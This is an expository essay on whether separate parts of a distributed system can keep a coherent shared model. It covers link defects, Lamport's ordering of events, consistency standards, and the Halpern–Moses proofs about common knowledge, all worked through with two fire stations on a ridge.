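# Whether a distributed system can keep a coherent shared model of the world when its parts are far apart and poorly connected

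## The question, and the ways in which parts can be poorly connected

A distributed system is a set of separate parts that work on something together and learn about one another only through messages. Consider two fire stations on either side of a ridge, with one wildfire burning on both slopes. Staff at station A can see the western slope, and staff at station B can see the eastern one. Each station has crews to send and keeps a wall map of the whole fire. The stations communicate over a poor radio link. As long as their maps agree and keep up with the fire, they can fight it much as a single brigade would. Otherwise, both stations may send crews to the same bridge, or neither may because each expects the other to cover it.

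The question is how far the parts of a distributed system can act on one coherent picture of the world when each part sees little of it and hears from the others late or not at all. It arises for computers that hold copies of one database, robots searching a building, the regions of a brain, the bees of a swarm and the offices of a ministry. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to the other cases.

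### Parts and their copies

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined a distributed system as a collection of distinct processes that are separated in space and communicate by exchanging messages. He also gave a test that does not mention distance. A system is distributed if the delay of a message is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. A single computer can therefore qualify, because signals take time to travel between its control unit, memory units, and input and output channels.

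Here, a part is any unit that has its own memory, observes some of the world and can act. A model of the world is whatever a part consults instead of going to look, such as a wall map, a bank's table of balances or a robot's estimate of where the walls are. A part's local view is the information it holds about the world at a given moment. Station A's local view combines the western slope as last seen from the window with the eastern slope as described in the last message from B.

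A keeps a copy of the eastern half of the map so that its staff don't have to radio B every time they need to know something about the far slope. They would have to wait for each reply, and a crew chief deciding between two roads may need several answers in a row. The questions would also take up room on the link, and if the radio failed or B burned down, A would have no information about half of the fire. The drawback of keeping a copy is that two copies of one fact can differ. This problem is as old as the theory. According to Lamport's later comment on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, the 1978 paper started from a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas on how to maintain duplicate databases.

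### Four defects of a link

"Poorly connected" can mean at least four things. *The Network is Reliable* (2014) starts from a well-known list of eight false assumptions about networks. The list has separate entries for the beliefs that the network is reliable, that it has no delay and that its bandwidth is infinite, and an engineer can make one of these mistakes without making the others.

Delay is the time a message takes to arrive. Suppose B's reports reach A complete and in order, but half an hour late, and the fire front advances two kilometres an hour. A's map of the eastern slope is then detailed, and every line on it was correct when B sent it, but it shows the front a kilometre behind its current position.

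Delay also makes the order of events unclear. Suppose A asks a regional dispatcher for the only helicopter and then radios B to say so, which prompts B to ask for it too. If A's request travels slowly, B's can reach the dispatcher first, even though B made it later. Lamport used an example like this to show that a central scheduler who serves requests as they arrive may not serve them in the order the parts made them. He concluded that "happened before" has a definite meaning only when a chain of events and messages leads from one event to the other. If A and B each send out a crew and no message passes between them in the meantime, neither departure could have influenced the other. Lamport calls such events concurrent, and without good clocks nobody at either station can tell which came first.

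Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a link can carry. Low bandwidth leaves the map coarse. Over a radio data link of 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte aerial photograph takes more than two hours to send. Ten grid references that trace the front, totaling 100 bytes, take less than a second. So B can keep A up to date on the outline of the fire, but B's staff must choose what to leave out without knowing exactly what A needs.

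People often confuse these two defects, low capacity and long delay, partly because companies that sell connections call capacity "speed". TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency*, an explainer from the days of telephone modems, illustrates the difference. Sending ten characters over a modem of 33,000 bits per second should have taken 2.4 milliseconds, but it took 102.4 because the equipment at the two ends added a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds. Eighty telephone lines side by side would have carried eighty times as much data, but each bit would still have arrived 100 milliseconds late. An aeroplane full of disks also has a long delay, about half a day, but its bandwidth is enormous. Cloudflare's *Making home Internet faster has little to do with “speed”* (2023) cites the company's finding that flying a terabyte of data from San Francisco to London is faster than uploading it at 100 megabits per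 second, which would take about 22 hours.

Delay can limit ordinary connections too. *Why 'Megafast' Internet Often Isn't* (Ford and Silber, 2014) cites figures from Google showing that going from one to two megabits per second halved the time a web page took to load, but that further increases soon helped less and less because delay had become the limit. Low bandwidth can itself cause delay, though. If B's staff insist on sending every photograph, the photographs queue, and an urgent warning behind them arrives hours late even though the link's own delay is tiny.

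The third defect is loss, where some messages never arrive. A late report eventually corrects the map to how things stood when the report was sent, but a lost one leaves an error in place until another message corrects it. If B reports that crew 3 has left the saddle of the ridge and the message is lost, A's map may show crew 3 on the saddle all night, with nothing to distinguish that false entry from the up-to-date ones next to it.

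The usual remedy is for A to acknowledge each report and for B to repeat any report that gets no acknowledgement. This works fairly well, but repeats use bandwidth and each attempt adds to B's wait. Another remedy is to give the network equipment larger buffers, so that it stores messages at busy moments instead of dropping them. This too can turn loss into delay. Long queues in oversized buffers, which engineers call bufferbloat, are one cause of the slow connections discussed in *Is it bandwidth or latency?* (2024), a short article from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The article points out that customers who complain of a slow line may have all the bandwidth they need.

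A partition is a break that splits the parts into groups that cannot reach each other. A rockfall takes out the relay mast on the ridge, and no messages get through for three hours. Resending them, which fixes ordinary loss, does not help until someone repairs the mast or finds another route. Meanwhile both stations keep observing, making decisions and updating their maps. Each station's map stays current for its own side but goes out of date for the other. When the link returns, the stations must reconcile their records, and may find that both have committed a crew to the same bridge. A second mast on another hill might have prevented this, provided that the same rockfall could not take out both, but more bandwidth or a faster radio would not have helped.

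Partitions can be frequent and long. California's CENIC network, which has more than 200 routers, had over 500 in five years. Of those with hardware causes, half lasted longer than 32 minutes and one in twenty lasted longer than three and a half days. Even a short partition can cause damage that outlasts it. In December 2012, a fault at GitHub, a company that hosts software code, blocked traffic between switches for 90 seconds. The company's file servers worked in pairs, with one active and one in reserve. In some pairs, the servers lost contact, both became active, and each sent the other a command to shut down. When the network recovered, the commands got through and both servers shut down. Repairs took five hours.

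Connections can also fail only in part. Alkhatib et al. (2022) study partial partitions, in which some machines in a cluster lose contact with each other while the rest can still reach everyone. In the ridge example, this would happen if two stations could not hear each other but a lookout tower could hear both. The tower's staff could pass messages between them if someone had arranged it beforehand. Otherwise the reports would be confusing, because the staff at station A would report that B was silent while the tower's staff would report that B was fine.

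The four defects can look alike from inside one station. After twenty minutes without a word from B, the staff at A cannot tell whether a report is late, B is still sending a large file, a message has been lost or the mast is down. B may also have burned, or may have had nothing to report. Only a clock helps here. Lamport remarks that failure has meaning only in the context of physical time, and in practice the parts of a system agree on a time limit and treat a longer silence as a failure. The limit is a guess. If it is too short, working stations are treated as failed, and if it is too long, the others keep waiting for a station that is gone.

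### Delay against the pace of events

Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly the thing being tracked changes. For five links, the table shows the delay of a message divided by the time the tracked thing takes to change enough to alter a decision. Each delay is a lower limit, calculated by dividing the distance by the speed of the signal. The speed for chips and cables is TidBITS's figure for optical fibre, 60 per cent of the speed of light in a vacuum. The distances, the nerve speed and the times of change are round numbers meant only to show the scale.

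| Link | Distance and signal speed | Shortest one-way delay | What the receiver tracks, and how soon it changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 2 cm at 180,000 km/s | 0.1 nanoseconds | The next tick of a 3-gigahertz clock: 0.33 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Across a brain | 10 cm at 10 m/s | 10 milliseconds | A thrown ball that covers two metres: 100 milliseconds | 0.1 |
| Across a data centre | 200 m at 180,000 km/s | 0.001 milliseconds | A record that changes 1,000 times a second: 1 millisecond | 0.001 |
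| Across the Atlantic | 6,000 km at 180,000 km/s | 33 milliseconds | A share price that changes 100 times a second: 10 milliseconds | 3 |
| Earth to Mars | 55 to 400 million km at 300,000 km/s | 3 to 22 minutes | A rover's wheel that starts to slip: 1 second | 180 to 1,300 |

A longer distance does not always mean a worse ratio. A chip two centimetres wide has a worse ratio than a data centre because its events are so much faster. Real delays also exceed these limits, sometimes greatly on short links, so slow equipment can leave even nearby parts poorly connected. TidBITS estimates that a signal needs at least 48 milliseconds to go from Stanford to MIT and back, and measured 85, less than twice that. A typical Ethernet connection of the same period took 0.3 milliseconds, which would raise the data centre's ratio from 0.001 to 0.3. A modem 18 kilometres from the internet provider took about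 a thousand times as long as the distance required, partly because it waited about 50 milliseconds for more data before sending what it had.

When the ratio is far below one, the parts can behave almost as if they were in one place. When it is above one, a report is typically out of date by the time anyone reads it. If the sender needs an answer before acting, the delay counts twice. The other defects also raise this ratio. A queue or a repeated message lengthens the effective delay, and a partition lengthens it for as long as the break lasts.

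The ratio depends on the fact as well as the link. Controllers on Earth cannot respond in time to a slipping wheel on Mars, but they can follow a dust storm that builds over two days, for which even the longest delay gives a ratio below 0.01. Suppose that messages between A and B take ten minutes. The roads on the two maps change over years, so the stations can share them easily. The fire front changes enough to matter in perhaps half an hour, which is workable. A shift of wind that can trap a crew in two minutes is too fast for the link, however well the staff draw their maps. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether A and B share a model of the fire without specifying which features of the fire.

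### What remains to settle

This raises three questions, one of which is what "coherent" should mean. It could mean that the two maps are identical, that they differ but never lead to conflicting orders, or that each station also knows what the other's map shows. A link that is good enough for one of these standards can be too poor for another.

The next question is how many messages and how much waiting the chosen kind of coherence requires. In his paper, Lamport describes a method by which every part carries out the same commands in the same order, with no central coordinator, so that all copies go through the same states. A part may carry out a command only once it has learned of every earlier command from every other part, so if a single part fails, all the others stop.

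The last question is who should decide what to do when the shared model is incomplete. Suppose the fire is moving towards the bridge, A has a crew ready, and B has been silent for twenty minutes. A can act on its local view and risk sending the crew needlessly, or wait and risk losing the bridge. Waiting makes sense if B's answer is likely to arrive before the fire does, and if conflicting actions by the two stations would do more harm than the delay. The first condition again depends on the ratio of the message delay to the time the fire takes to arrive. The stations could also have agreed beforehand that A is responsible for the bridge. A could then act without a message from B, though B may have the better view of the bridge.

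Companies that run large groups of AI agents, language models that work through many steps with tools, face the same three questions. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that agents in a team, each with only its own local context, can act on stale information and overwrite each other's work, just as networked computers can. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output in the run that produced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the run used 10,000 agents, which works out to an average of about 270 messages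 and 13 million tokens each. Unless the messages were enormous, most of what an agent wrote never reached the others.

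## What it can mean for separate parts to share a model

If the staff at A and B say they share a map of the fire, they may mean that they know the same things, or only that their wall maps have the same marks. Logicians have defined degrees of shared knowledge, and database designers degrees of agreement between records. Both are useful here, because staff can read the same map without knowing that the others have read it.

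### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, put two conditions on knowledge. What a part knows must be true, and it must depend only on the part's own history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. Under the definition they use most, a part knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to that part. Nobody needs to have inferred the fact, so the staff at A may "know" something that would take them a week to work out from their log.

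Suppose a village on the ridge has two roads. Fire has cut the western road, which only A can see, and a landslide has cut the eastern road, which only B can see. The village is cut off, but neither station's staff knows it, because A's staff can't rule out that the eastern road is open, and B's staff can't rule out that the western road is. Together, they still have distributed knowledge of the fact. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. In terms of possible situations, the village is cut off in every situation that neither staff can rule out.

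Each message that arrives raises the level of shared knowledge. When A radios B that the western road is gone, B's staff learn that the village is cut off, so someone knows. When their reply reaches A, everyone knows. A's staff also know that B's staff know, but B's staff can't be sure that their reply got through. Once A's acknowledgement reaches B, everyone knows that everyone knows. A's staff can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, so the next level takes another message, as does each level after that. Halpern and Moses write E for "everyone knows", E² for "everyone knows that everyone knows", and Eᵏ for k repetitions. A fact is common knowledge if Eᵏ holds for every k.

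If all the staff worked in one room and knew only what was on one wall map, these levels would be the same. Halpern and Moses hold that the levels are all distinct when the parts have separate memories and are joined by a network, and that for any two levels there is a task that a group can do at the higher one but not at the lower one.

The muddy children puzzle illustrates this. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the other foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children all answer at the same time, tell the truth and reason perfectly. The first k − 1 times, they all answer no. The next time, the muddy children answer yes.

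If only one child is muddy, she sees no mud on anyone else and answers yes to the first question. If two are muddy, Alice and Bob, each sees mud on the other and answers no to the first question. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she can infer from his no that she is muddy. She answers yes to the second question, and so does Bob, by the same reasoning. If three are muddy, each knows that if she were clean, the other two would answer yes to the second question. When they answer no, she infers that she is muddy and answers yes to the third.

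When two or more children are muddy, every child can already see that someone is, but without the father's announcement they would all go on answering no forever. Alice knows that someone is muddy because she can see mud on Bob. But for all she knows, she is clean herself and Bob sees no mud at all. So she does not know that Bob knows someone is muddy, and she would expect his first answer to be no whether or not she is muddy. In general, the children start at Eᵏ⁻¹, and the proof requires Eᵏ. The announcement supplies the missing level and all the higher ones because the children hear it as a group. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

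When a regional office faxes the same warning to stations A and B separately, it is like the father speaking to each child in private. Both stations have the warning, but neither can count on the other to act on it. A conference call is closer to a public announcement.

### Before, after and neither

The staff at A want to know what is happening at B now, but "now" is hard to define across a slow link. Lamport defined "happened before" as the smallest relation that meets three conditions. If events a and b occur in the same part and a comes first, then a happened before b. Sending a message happened before receiving it. And if a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other.

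Suppose a message takes ten minutes to cross the ridge, and it is noon at A. The latest news A can have from B left at 11:50, and a message A sends now will reach B at 12:10. Nothing that happens at B during those twenty minutes can have influenced A at noon or been influenced by it, so messages alone can't establish which moment in that period is B's "now". Good clocks would let the stations agree afterwards on what happened at noon, but A's staff still couldn't learn at noon what was happening at B. Lamport compares his definition to special relativity, which orders events by the messages that could be sent. He counts only messages that were actually sent, so the period is often longer than the twenty minutes caused by the link's delay.

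Stations without good clocks can still put all their events in one order. In Lamport's method, each station keeps a counter, raises it between any two of its own events, and stamps every message with the current value. A station that receives a message moves its counter past the stamp, unless it is already higher. If A sends a message stamped 40 and B's counter stands at 12, B moves to 41 or more. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that an event happened before. A fixed ranking of the stations, say A ahead of B, settles ties. Both stations can work out the same list for themselves, though its order is partly arbitrary, since other counters could produce a different list that respected "happened before" equally well.

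The list can also put requests in an order that surprises the people who use it. Suppose the chief at A files a request for a water tanker and then telephones a friend at B, who files another. If the first request is stamped 40 and the second 13, the second goes ahead of the first, because telephone calls don't update the counters. The chief could read out the stamp during the call so that the friend's request gets a higher one. Alternatively, the stations could use real clocks, which need to agree only to within slightly less than the shortest time in which news can pass between them. If nobody can make the call and file the request in under ten seconds, clocks that agree to within five seconds are good enough.

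### What the records show

Database designers use standards for shared records that specify the orders in which a system may present reads and writes to its users. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) surveys more than 50 such standards. Four of them cover most of the range. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2024) distinguishes these four by whether all operations must fit into a single sequence and by how closely the order must follow real time or cause and effect.

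Records are linearizable if all reads and writes fit into one sequence in which any operation that finished before another began also comes before it, whichever station performed it. Two linearizable maps therefore behave like a single map. Sequential consistency also requires a single sequence and keeps each station's operations in order, but it allows them to move earlier or later relative to the other station's, so a station may read out-of-date values. Under causal consistency, anyone who sees a write can also see the writes that could have led to it, but concurrent writes may appear in different orders at different stations. Eventual consistency requires only that all copies end up the same if people stop writing.

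A short history shows the differences. Both maps start with the bridge open, crew 3 on the saddle and crew 7 in camp. At 10:00 the staff at A mark the bridge as burning, so at 10:05 they mark crew 3 as going to the ford. At 10:06 the staff at B mark crew 7 as going to the bridge. After 10:10, A's staff look up crew 7, while B's staff look up crew 3 and then the bridge. The table shows four possible results. Each level also allows the results in the rows above it.

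| A's reading of crew 7 | B's readings of crew 3, then the bridge | Strongest level that allows this |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the bridge | Going to the ford; burning | Linearizable |
| Going to the bridge | On the saddle; open | Sequentially consistent |
| In camp | On the saddle; open | Causally consistent |
| In camp | Going to the ford; open | Eventually consistent |

Every write had finished before anyone read a map, so linearizability allows only the top row. In the second row, B's readings are out of date, but all the operations still fit a single sequence in which B's write and both of its readings come before everything at A.

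No single sequence fits the third row. A read crew 7 as still in camp, so that reading must come before B's write. B read crew 3 after that write, and B's reading must come before A sent crew 3 to the ford. But A sent crew 3 before reading crew 7, so A's reading would have to come before itself. Causal consistency allows the result because neither station had seen the other's entries. Nobody could detect the problem from one station alone, because each station's readings would be acceptable if the other's had been different. To rule it out, a station has to wait for the link, which is a serious drawback when the link breaks.

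In the fourth row, B's staff can see that crew 3 is going to the ford, but not that this is because the bridge is burning. They may well leave crew 7 on its way to the bridge.

"Causal" in this table means a slightly stronger version of causal consistency that designers call causal+. Hu and colleagues point out that plain causal consistency lets copies differ forever. In their example, two people change the time of the same reminder at the same moment, one to 7 p.m. and the other to 8 p.m. Each may keep reading their own time even after both have received both changes. Causal+ also requires that people who have seen the same writes read the same value.

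The difference between linearizable and sequentially consistent records matters when people also talk outside the system. Suppose A's staff update the map and then tell B by phone. As Hu and colleagues explain, a sequentially consistent system may place B's next entry before A's, since it has no record of the call. Linearizable records are also easier to combine. If the board for roads and the board for crews are each linearizable, so is the whole map, but two sequentially consistent boards can form a map that is not sequentially consistent.

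### Identical, compatible and divided maps

Two maps are compatible if at least one state of the fire would fit both. A map that details only the west is compatible with one that details only the east, and combining them gives the group's distributed knowledge. If one map shows the bridge standing at noon and the other shows it in the river at noon, no state fits both, so at least one map is wrong. Stations rarely need their maps to be more than compatible, except where they are about to act on the same spot.

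The stations can also divide the map on purpose. Staff at A might keep track of the roads and staff at B the water supplies, with each station knowing which one to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. A couple or a work team can draw on more than any one member remembers because the members also remember who knows what. The stations then mainly share a directory. It is short and changes rarely, so even a poor link can keep it up to date, but A's staff again need the link for every question about water. The directory can also be wrong. If A's staff believe that B is tracking the wind, and B's staff believe that A is, nobody is tracking it, and the group lacks even distributed knowledge of the wind.

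Matching maps do not guarantee that the stations' actions will fit together. Suppose both maps are identical and correctly show a bridge that needs one crew. If both stations follow the rule "send a crew to any bridge without one", two crews will set out, partly because the staff at both stations see the same thing and draw the same conclusion. They need some difference to break the tie, but it can be arbitrary, like the fixed ranking in Lamport's method. Conversely, stations with quite different maps can avoid collisions if A's crews always stay west of the stream and B's crews east of it.

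### Agreement and accuracy

All four standards for records concern what people write and read, not whether it is true. If a lookout at A mistakes dust for smoke and marks a fire, both maps can show it and the records can still be linearizable. The ladder of knowledge excludes this case by definition, since nobody can know something false, but the staff have to act on what they believe.

Halpern and Moses allow for this with a looser notion under which a part may hold false beliefs. In one of their examples, a message may take up to a fixed short time to arrive. The sender treats the message as common knowledge once it is sent, and the receiver does so once it arrives, so the sender's belief is false in between. They compare this to a database whose sites record the same transaction at slightly different times, so that actions taken in the meantime may clash. They consider it safe to act on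 such a belief in some cases, if no part will ever encounter evidence against it. A belief that a burned bridge is still standing does not meet this condition if a crew goes there, because the crew will see that the bridge is gone.

Rules for settling conflicts between records can make separate parts agree on something false. Suppose A's lookout sees the bridge burning at 10:00 and marks it on the map. At 10:02 a clerk at B, who has not received A's update, enters an hour-old report that the bridge is open. Under the common rule that the last write wins, both maps settle on "open", which removes the only sign that something was wrong. Hu and colleagues' definition of convergence also allows a reader to receive all the conflicting values. The staff would see both "burning" and "open", and if each entry carried the time of the observation, they could tell which to trust.

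### What different jobs need

Counting the crews on the fire requires only a weak form of sharing. The total is distributed knowledge from the start, and the task is done once somebody knows it. If a slightly old answer will do, eventual consistency is enough when each station keeps its own tally and a reader adds the two. It is not enough when both stations overwrite a single total, because one update can erase the other. Suppose there are ten crews, and A adds two and writes 12 while B adds three and writes 13. If the last write wins and B writes last, the map shows 13 crews instead of 15.

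A warning has to reach everyone in danger in time for them to act. Eventual consistency sets no deadline, so it is the wrong standard for warning of a wind shift that can trap a crew in two minutes. Viotti and Vukolić describe several standards that limit staleness by requiring every write to become visible within a fixed time. Causal order also matters, because an all-clear that arrives before the warning it cancels may leave a crew sheltering from a danger that has passed. For most warnings, it is enough that everyone knows. But if A's staff plan to light a backfire once B's crew has withdrawn, they also need to know that B's crew got the message, so B's crew has to acknowledge it.

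Acting at the same instant is far more demanding. Suppose A and B must light backfires on both slopes at once, and one fire alone would be worse than none. Halpern and Moses studied the same problem with two generals who must attack together or not at all. They proved that under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. No finite chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" is enough, and messages over an unreliable link cannot create common knowledge. A clock that everyone can see is a partial substitute, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Stations that agreed face to face to light their fires at five can therefore do so without a message. If one of them later wants to call it off by radio, they again have to coordinate over an unreliable link.

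Stations that draw on a shared reserve don't have to act simultaneously, but they must agree on who goes first. If 10,000 litres of fire retardant remain, and both stations read that figure and promise 8,000 litres to their crews, they have promised 6,000 litres too many, even if their maps match an hour later. This can happen because each station reads a value and then writes a new one that depends on it. Hu and colleagues note that this kind of operation needs a settled starting value, and that systems built around it may have to be linearizable.

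Lamport gave a procedure for the simplest reserve, a single resource that only one part can use at a time. To claim the tanker, A's staff put a stamped request in their own queue and send a copy to B. B's staff add it to their queue and return a stamped acknowledgement. A may take the tanker once its request is first in its own queue and it has received a message from B with a later stamp than the request. If messages arrive in the order they were sent, no earlier request from B can still be on its way at that point. If both stations file requests with the stamp 7, the fixed ranking puts A first in both queues. But A has to wait whenever messages from B stop arriving. For the retardant, the stations can avoid that wait by splitting the supply in advance, 5,000 litres each, though one may then run out while the other has plenty left.

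## Why unreliable links rule out common knowledge

When A and B must light their backfires together or not at all, neither station will light unless its staff are certain that the other is lighting too. Suppose the radio sometimes loses messages and the stations have no plan at the start of the night, but the radio happens to work perfectly until morning.

Two generals trying to attack together can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. They can't coordinate, however many messages they exchange. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. A version with two groups of gangsters was in print by 1975, and Jim Gray gave the problem its usual form, with two generals, in 1978.

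### The proof

A's staff could radio "light at five" and the stations could acknowledge each other's messages, but whoever sent the latest message can't be sure that it arrived, and so won't light.

Halpern and Moses rule out every other procedure by counting the messages that have arrived by the time the stations light their fires. If none has arrived, B's staff know of no plan and won't light their fire. Assume that k messages are never enough, and suppose a procedure works with k + 1. Whoever sent the last message lights a fire without knowing whether it arrived. Because the two fires are always lit together, the receiver must light one too, even if the message never came. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

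Halpern and Moses also derive the result from three premises about knowledge, which makes it easier to see what the stations would have to give up to avoid it.

One premise is that acting together with certainty requires common knowledge of the action. Each station follows a fixed rule, so what its staff do depends only on what they have seen and on their clock. Suppose both stations are lighting their fires. In any other situation that would look the same to A's staff, they would also be lighting, and so would B's, because the procedure is correct. A's staff therefore know that both are lighting, and B's staff know it by the same reasoning. This is true whenever both stations light, in every situation the procedure can produce, including all those the staff consider possible. Everyone therefore knows that everyone knows, and this reasoning can be repeated without end.

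Halpern and Moses call communication over a link "not guaranteed" if two conditions hold. It must always be possible that no more messages will arrive, and staff who have received nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has received anything either. Messages over such a link cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

Suppose that seven messages arrive during the night and the last one reaches B. A's staff receive nothing after that, so they cannot tell this night from one on which only six messages arrived. If some fact is common knowledge on the seven-message night, A's staff know that it is, because everyone who shares common knowledge knows that it is common knowledge. But they have the same information on the six-message night, so the fact must be common knowledge then too. By the same reasoning, it must be common knowledge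 on a night when five messages arrive, and eventually on a night when none do.

The remaining premise is that neither station lights its fire if no messages arrive. It is therefore never common knowledge on such a night that both are lighting, so it can't be common knowledge on any other night. Under any procedure that never goes wrong, the stations can't light without common knowledge, so they never light.

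Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, reject the idea that common knowledge is unattainable because finite beings can't know infinitely many things. If each part can be in only a finite number of states, common knowledge is the same as Eᵏ, k repetitions of "everyone knows", for some large k, and the parts can't reach that level either.

The proof still works if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time, because the staff still can't tell a night with seven deliveries from a night with six. Halpern states in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that, in this case, it can never become common knowledge that even one message has been delivered.

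### When every message arrives on time

Limiting the delay does not solve the problem either. In another example from Halpern and Moses, processor R2 sends processor D2 a message without a timestamp. The message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both processors know this from the start.

Let ε, the uncertainty in delivery time, be one second, and suppose R2 sends the message at noon. R2 can't be sure that D2 has it until 12:00:01. As far as D2 knows, the message arrived instantly and R2 needs another second to be sure, so D2 can't count on R2's being sure until one second after the message arrives. As far as R2 knows, the message arrived as late as 12:00:01, so R2 has to wait until 12:00:02 to know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has the message. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second. In general, k rounds take kε seconds, so common knowledge,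 which requires infinitely many rounds, would take forever however small ε is. Even with an uncertainty of one nanosecond, the processors would gain only a billion rounds per second.

If the message always took exactly one second, its sending would be common knowledge at 12:00:01, because D2 would know on receiving it that R2 had sent it one second earlier, and R2 would know that it was arriving at that moment. For achieving common knowledge this way, a link to Mars with a delay of exactly twenty minutes is better than a cable whose delay varies unpredictably by a microsecond. A shared clock also works if R2 writes "sent at noon" in the message. At 12:00:01 both processors can see that the time limit has passed, so the sending is common knowledge even though R2 may never learn which of the two delays occurred.

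Common knowledge has to reach everyone at the same instant. If station A's staff know that a fact is common knowledge, then it is common knowledge, so station B's staff must also know that it is. A known delay or a shared clock lets both stations gain common knowledge at the same instant, but an uncertain delay does not.

In real systems, there is always some uncertainty about when each part started and how long each message took. Halpern and Moses prove that under these conditions no new fact ever becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, taken literally, the theorem means variations in internet delay prevent any idea raised in a video meeting from becoming common knowledge by the end of the meeting. Even two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take slightly different times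 to register the handshake.

### What people manage without

People do make deals and hold meetings, so either common knowledge is less necessary than the proof suggests or people have something close enough to it. Fagin and colleagues think both can be true.

Fagin and colleagues observe that whether a fact becomes common knowledge depends on how finely one measures time. If the children in the muddy children puzzle take between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process each remark, a model that measures time in milliseconds has no common knowledge, while one that measures it in rounds of questions and answers does. They consider the coarser model good enough if the children would still do what the puzzle requires under the finer one. The children would, because each only has to give the right answer in each round. If they also had to answer at exactly the same instant, the coarser model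 would be misleading.

Halpern and Moses allow the parts of a system to act as if something were common knowledge if no part will ever find evidence to the contrary. A similar test makes this condition precise by requiring that each part could have observed the same things in an ideal run, in which the belief was true all along. If the radio always delivers within a second, the stations can usually treat a road closure as common knowledge as soon as A announces it. They can't if something depends on that second, for instance if A's staff send a crew during it into a space that B's crew was supposed to have left. If the radio loses messages, the mistake could last all night, and A's staff would discover it when they saw B's trucks on the closed road.

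The other way out is to ask for less than perfect simultaneity. Common knowledge of a fact φ can be defined as the weakest state X that satisfies

X ≡ E(φ ∧ X),

where E means "everyone knows". In words, everyone knows the fact and also knows that they are all in this state. Replacing E with something easier to achieve gives weaker forms of common knowledge, some of which ordinary links can provide.

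| Weaker form | What replaces "everyone knows" | What the link must provide | What the stations can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ε | Everyone comes to know within the same period of length ε | Delivery to all parts within ε of one another | Light fires at most ε apart |
| Eventual | Everyone knows at some time | Certain delivery, with no time limit | Adopt a new map symbol, each when the news arrives |
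| Timestamped | Everyone knows when their own clock shows T | Delivery within a known limit, and clocks that differ by a known amount at most | Work through a plan in numbered phases |
| Probable | Everyone thinks it sufficiently likely | A loss rate that the stations can estimate | Act together when they can afford a small risk of failure |

If every message arrives within ε, the stations can light their fires within ε of each other. A's staff send "light" and light their fire at once, and B's staff light theirs when the message arrives. Within-ε common knowledge holds as soon as A's staff send the message.

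Timestamps help when clocks are only roughly right. Suppose messages take at most ten minutes and the clocks differ by at most two. At noon on A's clock, A's staff send B a radio message: "Light at 12:12 on your own clock." The message arrives by 12:10 on A's clock, which is no later than 12:12 on B's. Each station lights its fire when its own clock shows 12:12, so the fires start at most two minutes apart.

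Eventual common knowledge requires more than reaching every level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" at some time. Suppose the generals acknowledge one another's messages forever and every messenger gets through. The generals eventually reach each level, but Halpern and Moses show that eventual common knowledge never holds, because at every stage the next messenger might have been captured.

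For the same reason, relaxing the timing doesn't help the stations if the radio can lose messages. Suppose they only want a guarantee that if one lights a fire, the other eventually will too, perhaps next week. Halpern and Moses prove that no procedure can guarantee even that, again assuming that neither station acts in silence. The last message may be lost, and a longer deadline doesn't help the staff waiting for it.

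Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the usual definition of common knowledge is at fault because it requires simultaneity. They tie each person's knowledge to an event instead of a shared instant. Suppose a carrier pigeon always arrives after seven or eight hours. When the sender releases it, he knows that the receiver will know what the note says once the pigeon arrives. When it arrives, the receiver knows that the sender knew this, and so on without end. By their definition, what the note says is common knowledge between the two, even though they don't acquire this knowledge at the same time.

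In their version of the generals' problem, one general learns around noon that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. He sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Each army needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither general has an accurate clock. If the generals waited for common knowledge in the usual sense, they would not have it before sundown, which is too late to prepare. But if the first general starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives, both will be ready in time.

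The definition works because either both events occur, possibly hours apart, or neither does. Fagin and colleagues require much the same for eventual coordination. If an emissary may never arrive, one event can occur without the other, so the new definition solves the problem of uncertain timing but not that of lost messages.

### Coordinating through silence

Stations on an unreliable link can still coordinate an action that they would take if no messages arrived. Halpern and Moses describe a procedure for two stations, A and B, whose clocks agree perfectly. Each sends "OK" at the start and then once every minute, but only if every earlier "OK" from the other arrived within a minute of being sent. If a message from A goes missing, B's staff notice at the next minute and send nothing. A's staff notice B's missing message at most a minute later, so both staffs then know that something has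 gone wrong.

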